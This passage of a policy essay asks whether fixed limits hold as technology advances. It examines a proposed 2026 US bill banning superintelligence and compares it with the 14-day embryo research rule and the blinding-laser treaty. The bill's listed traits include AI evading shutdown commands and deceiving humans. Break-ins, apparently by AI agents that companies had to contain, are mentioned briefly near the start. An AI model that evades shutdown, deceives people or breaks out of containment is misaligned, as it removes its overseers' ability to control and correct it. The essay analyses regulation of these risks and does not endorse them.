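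The shock also fades quickly. Once these people start paying attention, their baseline follows the present like everyone else's, and the gap they feel drops from 60 to 40, then to 30 and 25. Advocates of a limit therefore have little time to get it passed, but once passed, it can stay in force long after the alarm fades.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines when such periods lead to new laws. He calls the cause a focusing event, which is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and reaches policymakers and the public at about the same time. Congress had failed for well over a decade to agree on a broad oil spill law when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Birkland found that an event alone is not enough, and that it has the most effect when organized groups are ready to use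 it to press for a change in policy.

The Hugging Face break-in meets only part of his definition. It was sudden and showed that worse could happen, but it killed nobody and produced no images like those of oil-covered birds after a spill. The public learned about it in pieces. Anthropic's break-ins began in April but became public only at the end of July, so the companies had months to prepare their response before lawmakers knew about the break-ins. Advocates had a proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders presented in September, but the president opposed it and Congress was about to leave for an election.

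When pollsters repeat their questions from that autumn, the answers will help show whether the alarm is fading. The share who are "very concerned" about human survival is a better measure than the total who express any concern, because people can easily say they are mildly concerned. With about 1,400 people in each poll, a difference of less than 4 points could easily be chance, so a fall from 38% to 36% would not be good evidence of a change, but a fall to 28% would be.

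The yearly test for normalization among companies' safety staff would also work on the public. Each year, a pollster could describe the July attack to a new sample without naming it and ask how serious it was. For lawmakers, researchers could count congressional hearings after each incident, a method Baumgartner and Jones used to trace attention over decades. People might also rate the attack as less serious because companies had learned to contain their agents, so researchers would need to compare any decline with the number and severity of new break-ins.

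## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

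A permanent ban sets a fixed limit, unlike the company policies, which allowed any level of ability once safeguards were in place. But companies had been selling steadily stronger AI for almost four years by then, so the sponsors had to set their limits close to what existing systems could do. Existing systems had already far exceeded at least one of those limits.

### What the bill would ban

Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it either outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

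An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains. Suppose an AI system exceeds people in four of ten domains, equals them in three and falls short in three. It arguably meets the earlier definition, because it matches or exceeds people in seven domains, but fails the later one, because it exceeds them in only four. The difference could matter for Astra, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The sponsors may have raised the threshold to keep products already on sale out of the ban, or to use "superintelligence" in its ordinary sense.

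The bill also prohibits some systems that fall short of superintelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Reason, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* between them name the ability to:

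- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- carry out unauthorized cyberattacks
- evade commands to shut down
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, company decision-makers and people outside AI companies could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke the law. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known and serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone meant to break the law. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

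### A pause that starts below GPT-4

Besides these bans, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines by training compute. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold as at least 10^25 operations, which the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one not already released. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI.

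Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. An open letter that month had asked companies to stop at GPT-4's level, and the pause would begin at half that model's training compute. The pause would probably cover every leading AI product of 2026.

The threshold would also miss some capable systems. Training a model small enough to run on a phone can take as few as 9 × 10^23 operations, so the pause would not apply to that model even if it outperformed GPT-4.

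Under the pause, companies could keep offering models that were already on sale but could not change them. On Chatbot Arena, voters rejected the answers of unchanged models more often each month. If people's standards kept rising during a pause, they would become less satisfied with the same products and might blame the law. Their standards might instead level off, since no better models would be coming out. Without an exception, a company also could not retrain a released model to refuse a newly discovered kind of misuse.

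### The sponsors' case

Sanders argues that if the leaders of AI companies admit they are losing control of their products, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced ones. He told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar focuses on who decides, and said that companies in no other industry make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. OpenAI's behavior that summer partly supports him, because the company paused some of its training but decided for itself when to resume.

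Some people at AI companies agree. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Employees like these see more of the intermediate models than almost anyone, so they should be among the calmest if familiarity reliably removed concern. However, employees who sign public statements are not typical of their colleagues.

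In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, Casar also compared the 2026 models with the first ChatGPT, from four years earlier, rather than with the previous release. Observers who adapt to each new release leave out this longer comparison.

### Would it outlaw AI already in use?

In early September Casar said there was still time to put the rules into effect, according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. That may be true for superintelligence, but it already seems late for the precursor traits, judging by the sponsors' own press release. In the release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they claim that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and "automate research to build smarter AI".

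In Reason, Del Schlangen argues from this passage that if the sponsors are right about current models, those models already have some of the listed traits, and the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies develop today. He also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

The objection about harm isn't very persuasive by itself. Governments ban possessing nerve gas without waiting for somebody to use it, and if superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors believe, a law that applied only after the damage would be useless. Schlangen's point about existing systems is stronger, but it depends on what "automate" means. If automating part of the work is enough, AI has had this trait for years, because programmers use it to write the code that trains new models. If the word refers to the whole process, probably no current system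 qualifies. The press release supports both readings, since Casar also talks there about AI developing new AI "instead of humans".

The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so it might not shut down every system with a prohibited trait. Removal might work for an ability that few customers need, such as designing viruses. It would be much harder for AI research, which consists largely of programming and data analysis, skills that many customers pay for. A court would also have to decide whether a model that has learned to refuse such work still has the capacity for it. The same uncertainty weakened OpenAI's old post-mitigation score.

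The ban on possession could apply to far more than the companies, because anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the six traits would possess a prohibited system.

Casar has since suggested a narrower ban. On 6 November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against it and thought even some Republicans might support it. Such a bill could leave out deception, shutdown commands and the new department. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, so the narrower proposal would have the same trouble with the terms "automate" and "greatly accelerate".

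A stricter definition would be easier to evade. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes recursive self-improvement as AI building more advanced versions of itself "without human input". If a ban used that wording, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step.

### How much is "greatly"?

Casar's post came a day after METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR's researchers had worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to interviews and to data on training, compute and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster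 growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number.

A court that had to decide whether Anthropic's AI "greatly" accelerates research would have several figures to choose from:

| Measure | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |
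| METR's overall estimate | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's capabilities index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall estimate, counting only the part due to AI | About 1.8 times |
| The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| The system card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |

The 1.8 follows from METR's other numbers. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. If a judge decided that "greatly" means at least doubling, Anthropic's AI would be far over the limit according to the staff, but just under it by the 1.8 figure, which counts only AI's share.

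The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the staff's figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's use of a similar survey for its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Even accurate answers could be consistent with the lower figures. If researchers spend half their time on work that AI makes twelve times as fast, and the other half waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, they finish only about 1.85 times as fast.

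The capabilities index has its own problems. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The starting date would also matter a lot in a law. If a regulator compared each year with the one before, a company that doubled its pace in 2026 and kept that pace in 2027 would show no acceleration that year, although it would still be moving twice as fast as in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this by comparing the speed of AI research with its speed in 2024.

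METR also measured a company's pace, whereas the bill describes a trait of an AI system. Anthropic's staff used several models over those months and presumably got better at using them, so a prosecutor would have to work out how much of the acceleration any single model could cause.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". A government department could demand the missing data, so the secrecy is a bigger problem for the public than for a regulator. Full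 access wouldn't remove the uncertainty, though, since METR's researchers saw the evidence and still gave a range from 1.3 to 3.

People disagree even about a company's own wording. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

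Lawmakers could replace "greatly" with a specific test, a baseline period and a numerical limit. If they set the limit at 1.5 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 on Anthropic's index, Anthropic would almost certainly exceed it. But it would then be obvious that the law applied to AI already in use, and its supporters would have to defend that. With the vague wording, they can put off that argument until somebody has to enforce the law.

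### Alarm and dependence

Lawmakers might refuse to ban something AI can already do because people no longer find the ability alarming, or because people depend on products that have it. Only the loss of alarm is normalization. A programmer who uses Claude all day might be frightened by the idea of AI building its own successor and still oppose a law that took Claude away.

People who follow AI closely still seem alarmed by its role in AI research. Mowshowitz writes that METR's report led many of them to expect powerful AI sooner, and Casar reacted within a day. Most other people may never have noticed this ability, in which case they can't have got used to it. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that chatbots already answered everyday questions well enough, so ordinary users saw little of that year's progress. The biggest advances were in coding tools that most journalists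 and policymakers didn't use.

Dependence on AI is easier to see. Tom's Guide addresses its readers as people who might lose ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini under the bill, and tells them they have no immediate reason to worry. Hardly anyone lost a tool they were using when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, but by 2026 a ban on AI that speeds up AI research could take away tools people need for their jobs. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its future shareholders could lose money if the government dissolved the company.

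An advocate who confuses the two obstacles will probably choose the wrong remedy. More evidence of danger might persuade people who are no longer alarmed, but it won't help those who are already alarmed and depend on the product. They would need an exemption for existing systems or time to switch. The pause partly provides this by leaving released models online, but the ban on precursor traits does not, at least on Schlangen's reading.

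A pollster could measure the two obstacles separately by asking half of a sample about a ban that removes existing products and the other half about the same ban with an exemption for them. If support was 35% without the exemption and 60% with it, dependence would be a large part of the problem. If support was low in both groups, the pollster would need to ask why, because people who are alarmed and would lose nothing under the ban may still oppose it because they distrust the government or worry about China.

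### A number that officials can change

The European Union's AI Act uses the same number for a milder purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, manage serious risks and report serious incidents, though it can contest the presumption. Because crossing the threshold leads to duties rather than a halt, setting it too low does much less damage than it would under the American bill.

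The Commission can change the European threshold to reflect "the state of the art", unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The law therefore allows the baseline to move as AI advances. This makes sense if the aim is to supervise the most advanced models, but it would defeat a rule meant to keep AI below a certain level.

Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require federal evaluation of advanced systems, which it also identifies by training compute. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A state department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

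Leaving a compute threshold alone would not keep the permitted level of ability constant, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, while the largest training runs grow fourfold. These rates are only illustrative. A secretary who wanted to keep the permitted ability constant would have to lower the threshold, and one who wanted it to keep pace with the largest models would have to raise it:

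| Years after the law | Threshold that holds ability constant | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

After three years, a threshold fixed at 10^25 would allow models that would have needed 27 times that much compute at the start. A threshold that rose with the compute used for the largest models would allow models that would have needed about 1,700 times the original limit.

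An adjustable threshold can protect a limit only if the law says what the adjustment is for. Congress could let the secretary lower the threshold but require a congressional vote to raise it. It could also tie the threshold to the abilities of a few frozen models, so that an official would have to show that a higher threshold wouldn't permit anything more capable than those models. Without such rules, a president who wanted faster progress could appoint a secretary who would raise the threshold every year.

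Holding ability constant would also impose a growing burden. In the example, the threshold falls after three years to less than half the compute of the phone-sized model. The government would have to monitor universities and small companies as well as a handful of large ones, and a limit that affects so many people may be hard to keep for reasons unrelated to shifting baselines.

### After the election

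On 3 November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, called for the party to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions of the bill were still in committee. If Congress doesn't pass them before the new members take office in January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

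Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers in the election, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed, but the campaigns were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, not superintelligence. Even some groups that worry about superintelligence have kept their distance from the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

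Introducing a bill requires little political will. The two versions are numbered 10538 and 5493, which suggests that members had introduced about 16,000 bills in that Congress, and most bills never become law. The change in Sanders's proposals is better evidence that concern can grow during gradual progress. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on data centers, and nine months later he wanted to ban superintelligence permanently.

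Even if a new Congress passed the ban, the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump opposes the bill, but he seems aware of how far AI has come. He told the United Nations in September that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

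## The 14-day limit on embryo research

The superintelligence bill is not law, so nobody can yet say how well its limits would hold. An older case is embryo research, where a 1990 British law forbids growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Many other countries have adopted the same limit. For the first 26 years, no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. Now the law, rather than technical ability, stops the experiments. Britain's fertility regulator wants a longer limit, but Parliament has not changed it.

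### A number everyone can count

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Scientists could now make human embryos in a dish, and no British law covered what they did with them. The idea of a 14-day limit dates from 1979, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *IVF 14-day rule* (2021). It became law through the work of a British committee, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, that reported in 1984. Bristows' *Human embryo research should we re-draw the line* describes how the committee weighed the benefits of research against fears of "unscrupulous scientists" and the belief that embryos deserve special protection.

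At about day 15, a faint line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the body begins to form along it. Until around then, one embryo can still split into twins. The committee therefore took the streak as the beginning of an individual's development and chose a limit just before it. It had other candidates, such as the 17 days suggested by the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, when the nervous system begins to form.

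According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), Warnock admitted that the exact number was arbitrary but denied that the committee had drawn it "out of a hat". She wanted a number because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". A rule against experiments on "individuals" would have left scientists and inspectors to argue about each embryo. Under the Act, researchers must stop when the primitive streak appears or at 14 days, whichever comes first, so an inspector can check the dates in a laboratory's records.

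The limit also saved embryo research from a ban. In 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would in effect have banned the research, and it failed only because it ran out of time. Five years later the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to exceed that limit, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. It also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license clinics and laboratories.

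### When laboratories caught up

Scientists gave up almost nothing by accepting the 14-day limit in return for legal research, because they had rarely kept a human embryo alive in the lab past day nine. IVF clinics transfer embryos to the womb within about a week. In May 2016, teams led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at the University of Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University in New York reported that they had grown human embryos for 12 to 13 days. The embryos attached to the dish much as they would to a womb and continued to organize themselves without maternal tissue. Both teams stopped because of the 14-day rule.

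*Nature* published the Rockefeller results alongside a call by Insoo Hyun, Amy Wilkerson and Josephine Johnston to revisit the rule. Habituation is a poor explanation for the pressure on the limit, because it began as soon as the limit blocked experiments that scientists could do, before anyone had time to get used to 13-day embryos. Other teams have since kept monkey embryos alive for 25 days, which suggests that human embryos could also last well beyond 14.

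The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which many universities and journals follow, used to prohibit growing embryos past 14 days. In 2021 the society removed this prohibition without proposing a new limit. It called for public discussion and said that specialist committees could consider longer experiments case by case in countries where the law allowed them and the public broadly supported them.

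In November 2024, the HFEA's board backed extending the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The HFEA said that scientists were increasingly able to sustain embryos beyond 14 days, but that any new limit would require a change in the law.

Parliament has not made that change. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a minister said the government had no time to reform the Act in the current session (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The regulator had also stopped pressing for the change, at least for that debate. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for members, calls for changes to patient safety, online services and penalties for clinics, but not to the 14-day limit.

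The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethics in medicine and biology, is reviewing the rule and planned to publish its conclusions in autumn 2026. The conclusions do not seem to have appeared by 3 December, when the Council's *Public dialogue* still invited people to explore three possible approaches.

On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research. Previously they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos exclusivamente para investigar* (2026) reports that they may still keep these embryos for no more than 14 days, although the country's Health Council recommended 28 days in 2023.

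### Why 28, and why not

Supporters of an extension want to study the third and fourth weeks of development, when the organs begin to form. Knowledge of this period might help doctors prevent early miscarriages, heart defects and spina bifida, according to Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?*. It might also explain why some IVF attempts fail, as about 70% do. After about 28 days, researchers can study tissue from terminated pregnancies, so they have less need for embryos grown in a dish.

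Sarah Norcross directs the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that campaigns for a longer limit. She argues that the current limit also deters research that comes close to day 14, because researchers find it harder to get permission and funding for it. She cites a 2017 YouGov poll, a 2022 Ipsos survey and a 2023 public dialogue as evidence that the British public is open to an extension. All three came after the 2016 experiments, so they can't show whether opinion was different before.

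The medical benefits are still only predicted. Nobody has published a study of human embryos grown to day 28, and without a womb and a working placenta, an embryo might develop too abnormally in its fourth week for researchers to learn much about pregnancy from it.

*HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* distinguishes two groups who oppose extending the limit. Some reject all embryo research, while others accept the current rule but want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before anyone extends it. In the Lords debate, the Bishop of Chelmsford, who had children through IVF, accepted that later research might bring treatments. But she thinks researchers should not go past day 14 because individuality matters to an embryo's moral status. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* adds the practical objection that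 an extension would put Britain out of step with most other countries.

Better laboratory technique can weaken a reason based on safety, but not the bishop's reason. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, writes that 70 countries prohibit changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants would inherit, and that scientists have long considered such changes too dangerous. In 2026 two studies edited embryos much more precisely than before. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who six years earlier had thought editing embryos was a "non-starter", now considers it a possible future treatment. She changed her mind because of new evidence about the danger, not because she had grown used to it. Lawmakers who had justified their ban only by the danger would now have a weaker case for it.

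### How one step can lead to another

Opponents of the Dutch law fear that looser rules will gradually lead to further interventions on embryos, according to Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d'embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026). This is a slippery-slope argument, a kind that people often dismiss as a fallacy. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Eugene Volokh, the law professor who collected the political uses of the frog story, examined how a first decision could make a second one more likely, even when some supporters of the first oppose the second. Several of the mechanisms he described apply to the 14-day rule.

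Extending the limit once can make it easier to extend again. If Parliament allowed 28 days, laboratories would buy equipment and inspectors would learn to monitor older embryos, so a later move to 35 days would require less new equipment and training. A procedural change could also make later extensions easier. Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, suggested in the Lords that the law could allow ministers to extend the limit by statutory instrument, a kind of order that Parliament can approve or reject but usually can't amend. A government could then raise the limit again without a new Act.

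The first step can also change people's attitudes, because many people take the law as a guide to what is acceptable. After ten years of legal research on 20-day embryos, voters might conclude that such embryos matter less than they had thought. People may also tolerate a series of changes because each seems too small to fight over. A move from 14 days to 28 is not such a change, because it doubles the limit and gets plenty of attention, but a later move from 28 to 30 would be.

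Volokh's most surprising mechanism requires no change of attitude at all. Suppose that members of Parliament fall into three groups:

| Share of members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 28 days | 14 days | No fixed limit |
| 35% | No fixed limit | 28 days | 14 days |
| 30% | 14 days | No fixed limit | 28 days |

The third group wants to keep 14 days because of the primitive streak. If that line goes, it sees nothing special about 28 and would rather have a committee judge each experiment. A proposal to abolish the limit outright would lose by 35 to 65. But a proposal for 28 days would win by 70 to 30, and a later proposal to replace 28 days with no fixed limit would win by 65 to 35. The 35% who voted for 28 days because they wanted a fixed limit would have helped to remove it. (A vote to go back to 14 days would then also win, so the slope matters only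 if going back is harder than going forward, for instance because Parliament doesn't want to reopen the subject.)

The history of the Act shows that these mechanisms don't always operate. Parliament has loosened the rules around the 14-day limit several times:

| Subject | Under the original Act | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growing an embryo in the laboratory | 14 days | 14 days |
| Storing a frozen embryo | 5 years | Up to 55 years, with renewed consent |
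| Purposes of research | Mainly infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disease | Also other serious diseases, since 2001 |
| Embryos that combine human and animal material | Only a brief fertility test | Legal for research under licence, since the 2008 reform |

Even if each of these steps made the next one easier, the first row did not change in 36 years.

The storage limit is the closest comparison because it is also a number in the same Act, and it became eleven times as long. It was affecting patients by 1996, when the first five-year periods ran out. The government allowed longer storage for those who consented, and clinics destroyed about 3,000 embryos whose owners had not replied. More people came to have a personal interest in storage as the number of IVF patients rose from just over 6,000 in 1991 to more than 52,000 in 2023, according to the HFEA. The 14-day limit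 directly restricts only a small number of research teams, and any patients who might benefit from their work don't yet know it. The original Act also let ministers extend the storage period by regulation, and Deech would now like them to have the same power over the 14-day limit.

IVF has become normal. It now accounts for about one in 32 British births, and Lord Winston, a pioneer of the treatment, told the Lords that it should no longer have a special regulator. Yet many people who are comfortable with IVF still want limits on embryo research, as the bishop does.

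### Lines that stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason some limits hold better than others in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He studied how enemies in a war can observe limits without negotiating them. Each side will stop only where it expects the other to stop too, so both look for a point that stands out from its surroundings, such as a river, an old border or the difference between using poison gas and using none. "No gas" is easier to recognize than "a little gas" because neither side knows how much gas the other will tolerate, and slightly more than whatever amount they settle on would look much the same.

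Day 14 is a fairly conspicuous limit. It falls just before a visible event in the embryo, it is exactly two weeks, and scientists in many countries have followed it for decades. Long use can make a limit conspicuous even if the original choice was partly arbitrary. The Royal College proposed a 17-day limit in the 1980s, also for a biological reason, but hardly anyone remembers it.

A 28-day limit would have some of the same advantages. It is four weeks, and Briefly's *Human embryo research*, a set of excerpts from an article in favor of the change, points out that the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes at about that time and would provide a visible marker. But everyone would know that the limit had already moved once. People who proposed 35 days could cite that extension as a precedent, and people who defended 28 could no longer say that the limit had always held.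 The stem cell society's 2021 guidelines dropped the 14-day limit without replacing it, so they give scientists no obvious place to stop.

Schelling's argument only partly applies to a national law, because Parliament can choose any number, even 19 days, and courts will enforce it. A conspicuous line matters more for agreement between countries and for later lawmakers deciding whether to move it.

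A conspicuous limit can also stay in place while new research falls outside it. Scientists can now use stem cells to build models that imitate early embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that existing British rules, including the 14-day limit, don't cover these models. A similar law in Australia did cover them, and it effectively halted the research. The council recommends that Britain treat the models as legally distinct from embryos and adopt separate "red lines", including a ban on implanting them in a person or an animal.

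### Weapons that blind

The 14-day rule is a limit of degree, which permits research up to a point on a scale. As technique improves, scientists can approach that point and then pass it by one more day. The proposed ban on implanting embryo models is a limit of kind. It forbids a type of act altogether, so there is no scale to move along, though people can still argue about which acts it covers.

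The treaty on blinding laser weapons shows how a limit on a kind of technology can work. In October 1995, a United Nations conference in Vienna adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It took effect in 1998, and about 110 states have joined. In 1995, such weapons existed but no army used them widely. A Chinese company had offered a portable one for sale, and the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that year. Governments therefore had few weapons to give up, and the Red Cross and other campaigners could describe the injuries before any army depended on the weapons.

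The ban appears to have held well. No state is confirmed to have used a laser designed to blind people permanently in war since the protocol took effect. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two of its pilots, and in 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors. China denied both accusations. Temporary blinding would not break the protocol.

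Lasers have become far more powerful since 1995, and armies now use them to shoot down drones. This has put little pressure on the ban on blinding lasers, because it depends on what a weapon is for and sets no maximum power. For the same reason, the protocol exempts blindness that results incidentally from legitimate uses, such as attacks on an enemy's optical equipment. It also doesn't forbid states to develop or store the banned weapons, and it has no inspections, so a state might secretly build them.

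This limit also includes a number, although it is based on kind rather than degree. The protocol counts a loss of vision as a serious disability if a person sees worse than 20/200 with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision can read from 20 feet what a person with normal sight can read from 200. But the number measures the injury, and human eyes don't improve each year as laboratory techniques do.

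In *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that this treaty showed states could ban fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control, before armies used them. Governments began discussing such weapons in the same UN forum in 2014 but had not agreed on a treaty ten years later. Autonomy is harder to isolate than blinding because a weapon can leave more or less of a decision to a person, so a ban on "full" autonomy again requires choosing a point on a scale. Software that helps a weapon find its target also has many more military uses than a laser that destroys eyesight.

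### What two survivors can prove

The two cases refute the claim that technical progress always weakens a fixed limit, but they don't show how often it does. Both limits are famous partly because they lasted, so someone looking for well-known survivors would find them even if only one in five such limits survived for 30 years. A fairer test would start with every numerical limit that a parliament adopted in, say, 1990, and record when technology reached each one and what lawmakers then did. The storage limit would count as a failure in that study.

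The cases are also a weak test of whether limits of kind hold better than limits of degree. The laser ban differs from the 14-day rule in other ways that could explain its success. Blinding lasers offered militaries little that other weapons couldn't, whereas researchers believe they could learn a lot from studying embryos in the third and fourth weeks. If the lasers had been decisive in war, governments might have left the protocol or built them anyway.

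The 14-day rule has faced a real test only since 2016. Within five years, the main international guidelines no longer prohibited longer experiments, and within nine, the British regulator wanted to double the limit. British law has not changed, but this may be partly because the parliamentary timetable is full. Parliament has also not given the regulator the power to fine clinics, although several speakers in the Lords debate supported this and none is recorded as opposing it. When a company that arranged IVF online announced just before Christmas 2024 that it was closing, the regulator had no authority to help its patients, and 18 months later ministers still had no date for a bill to change that.
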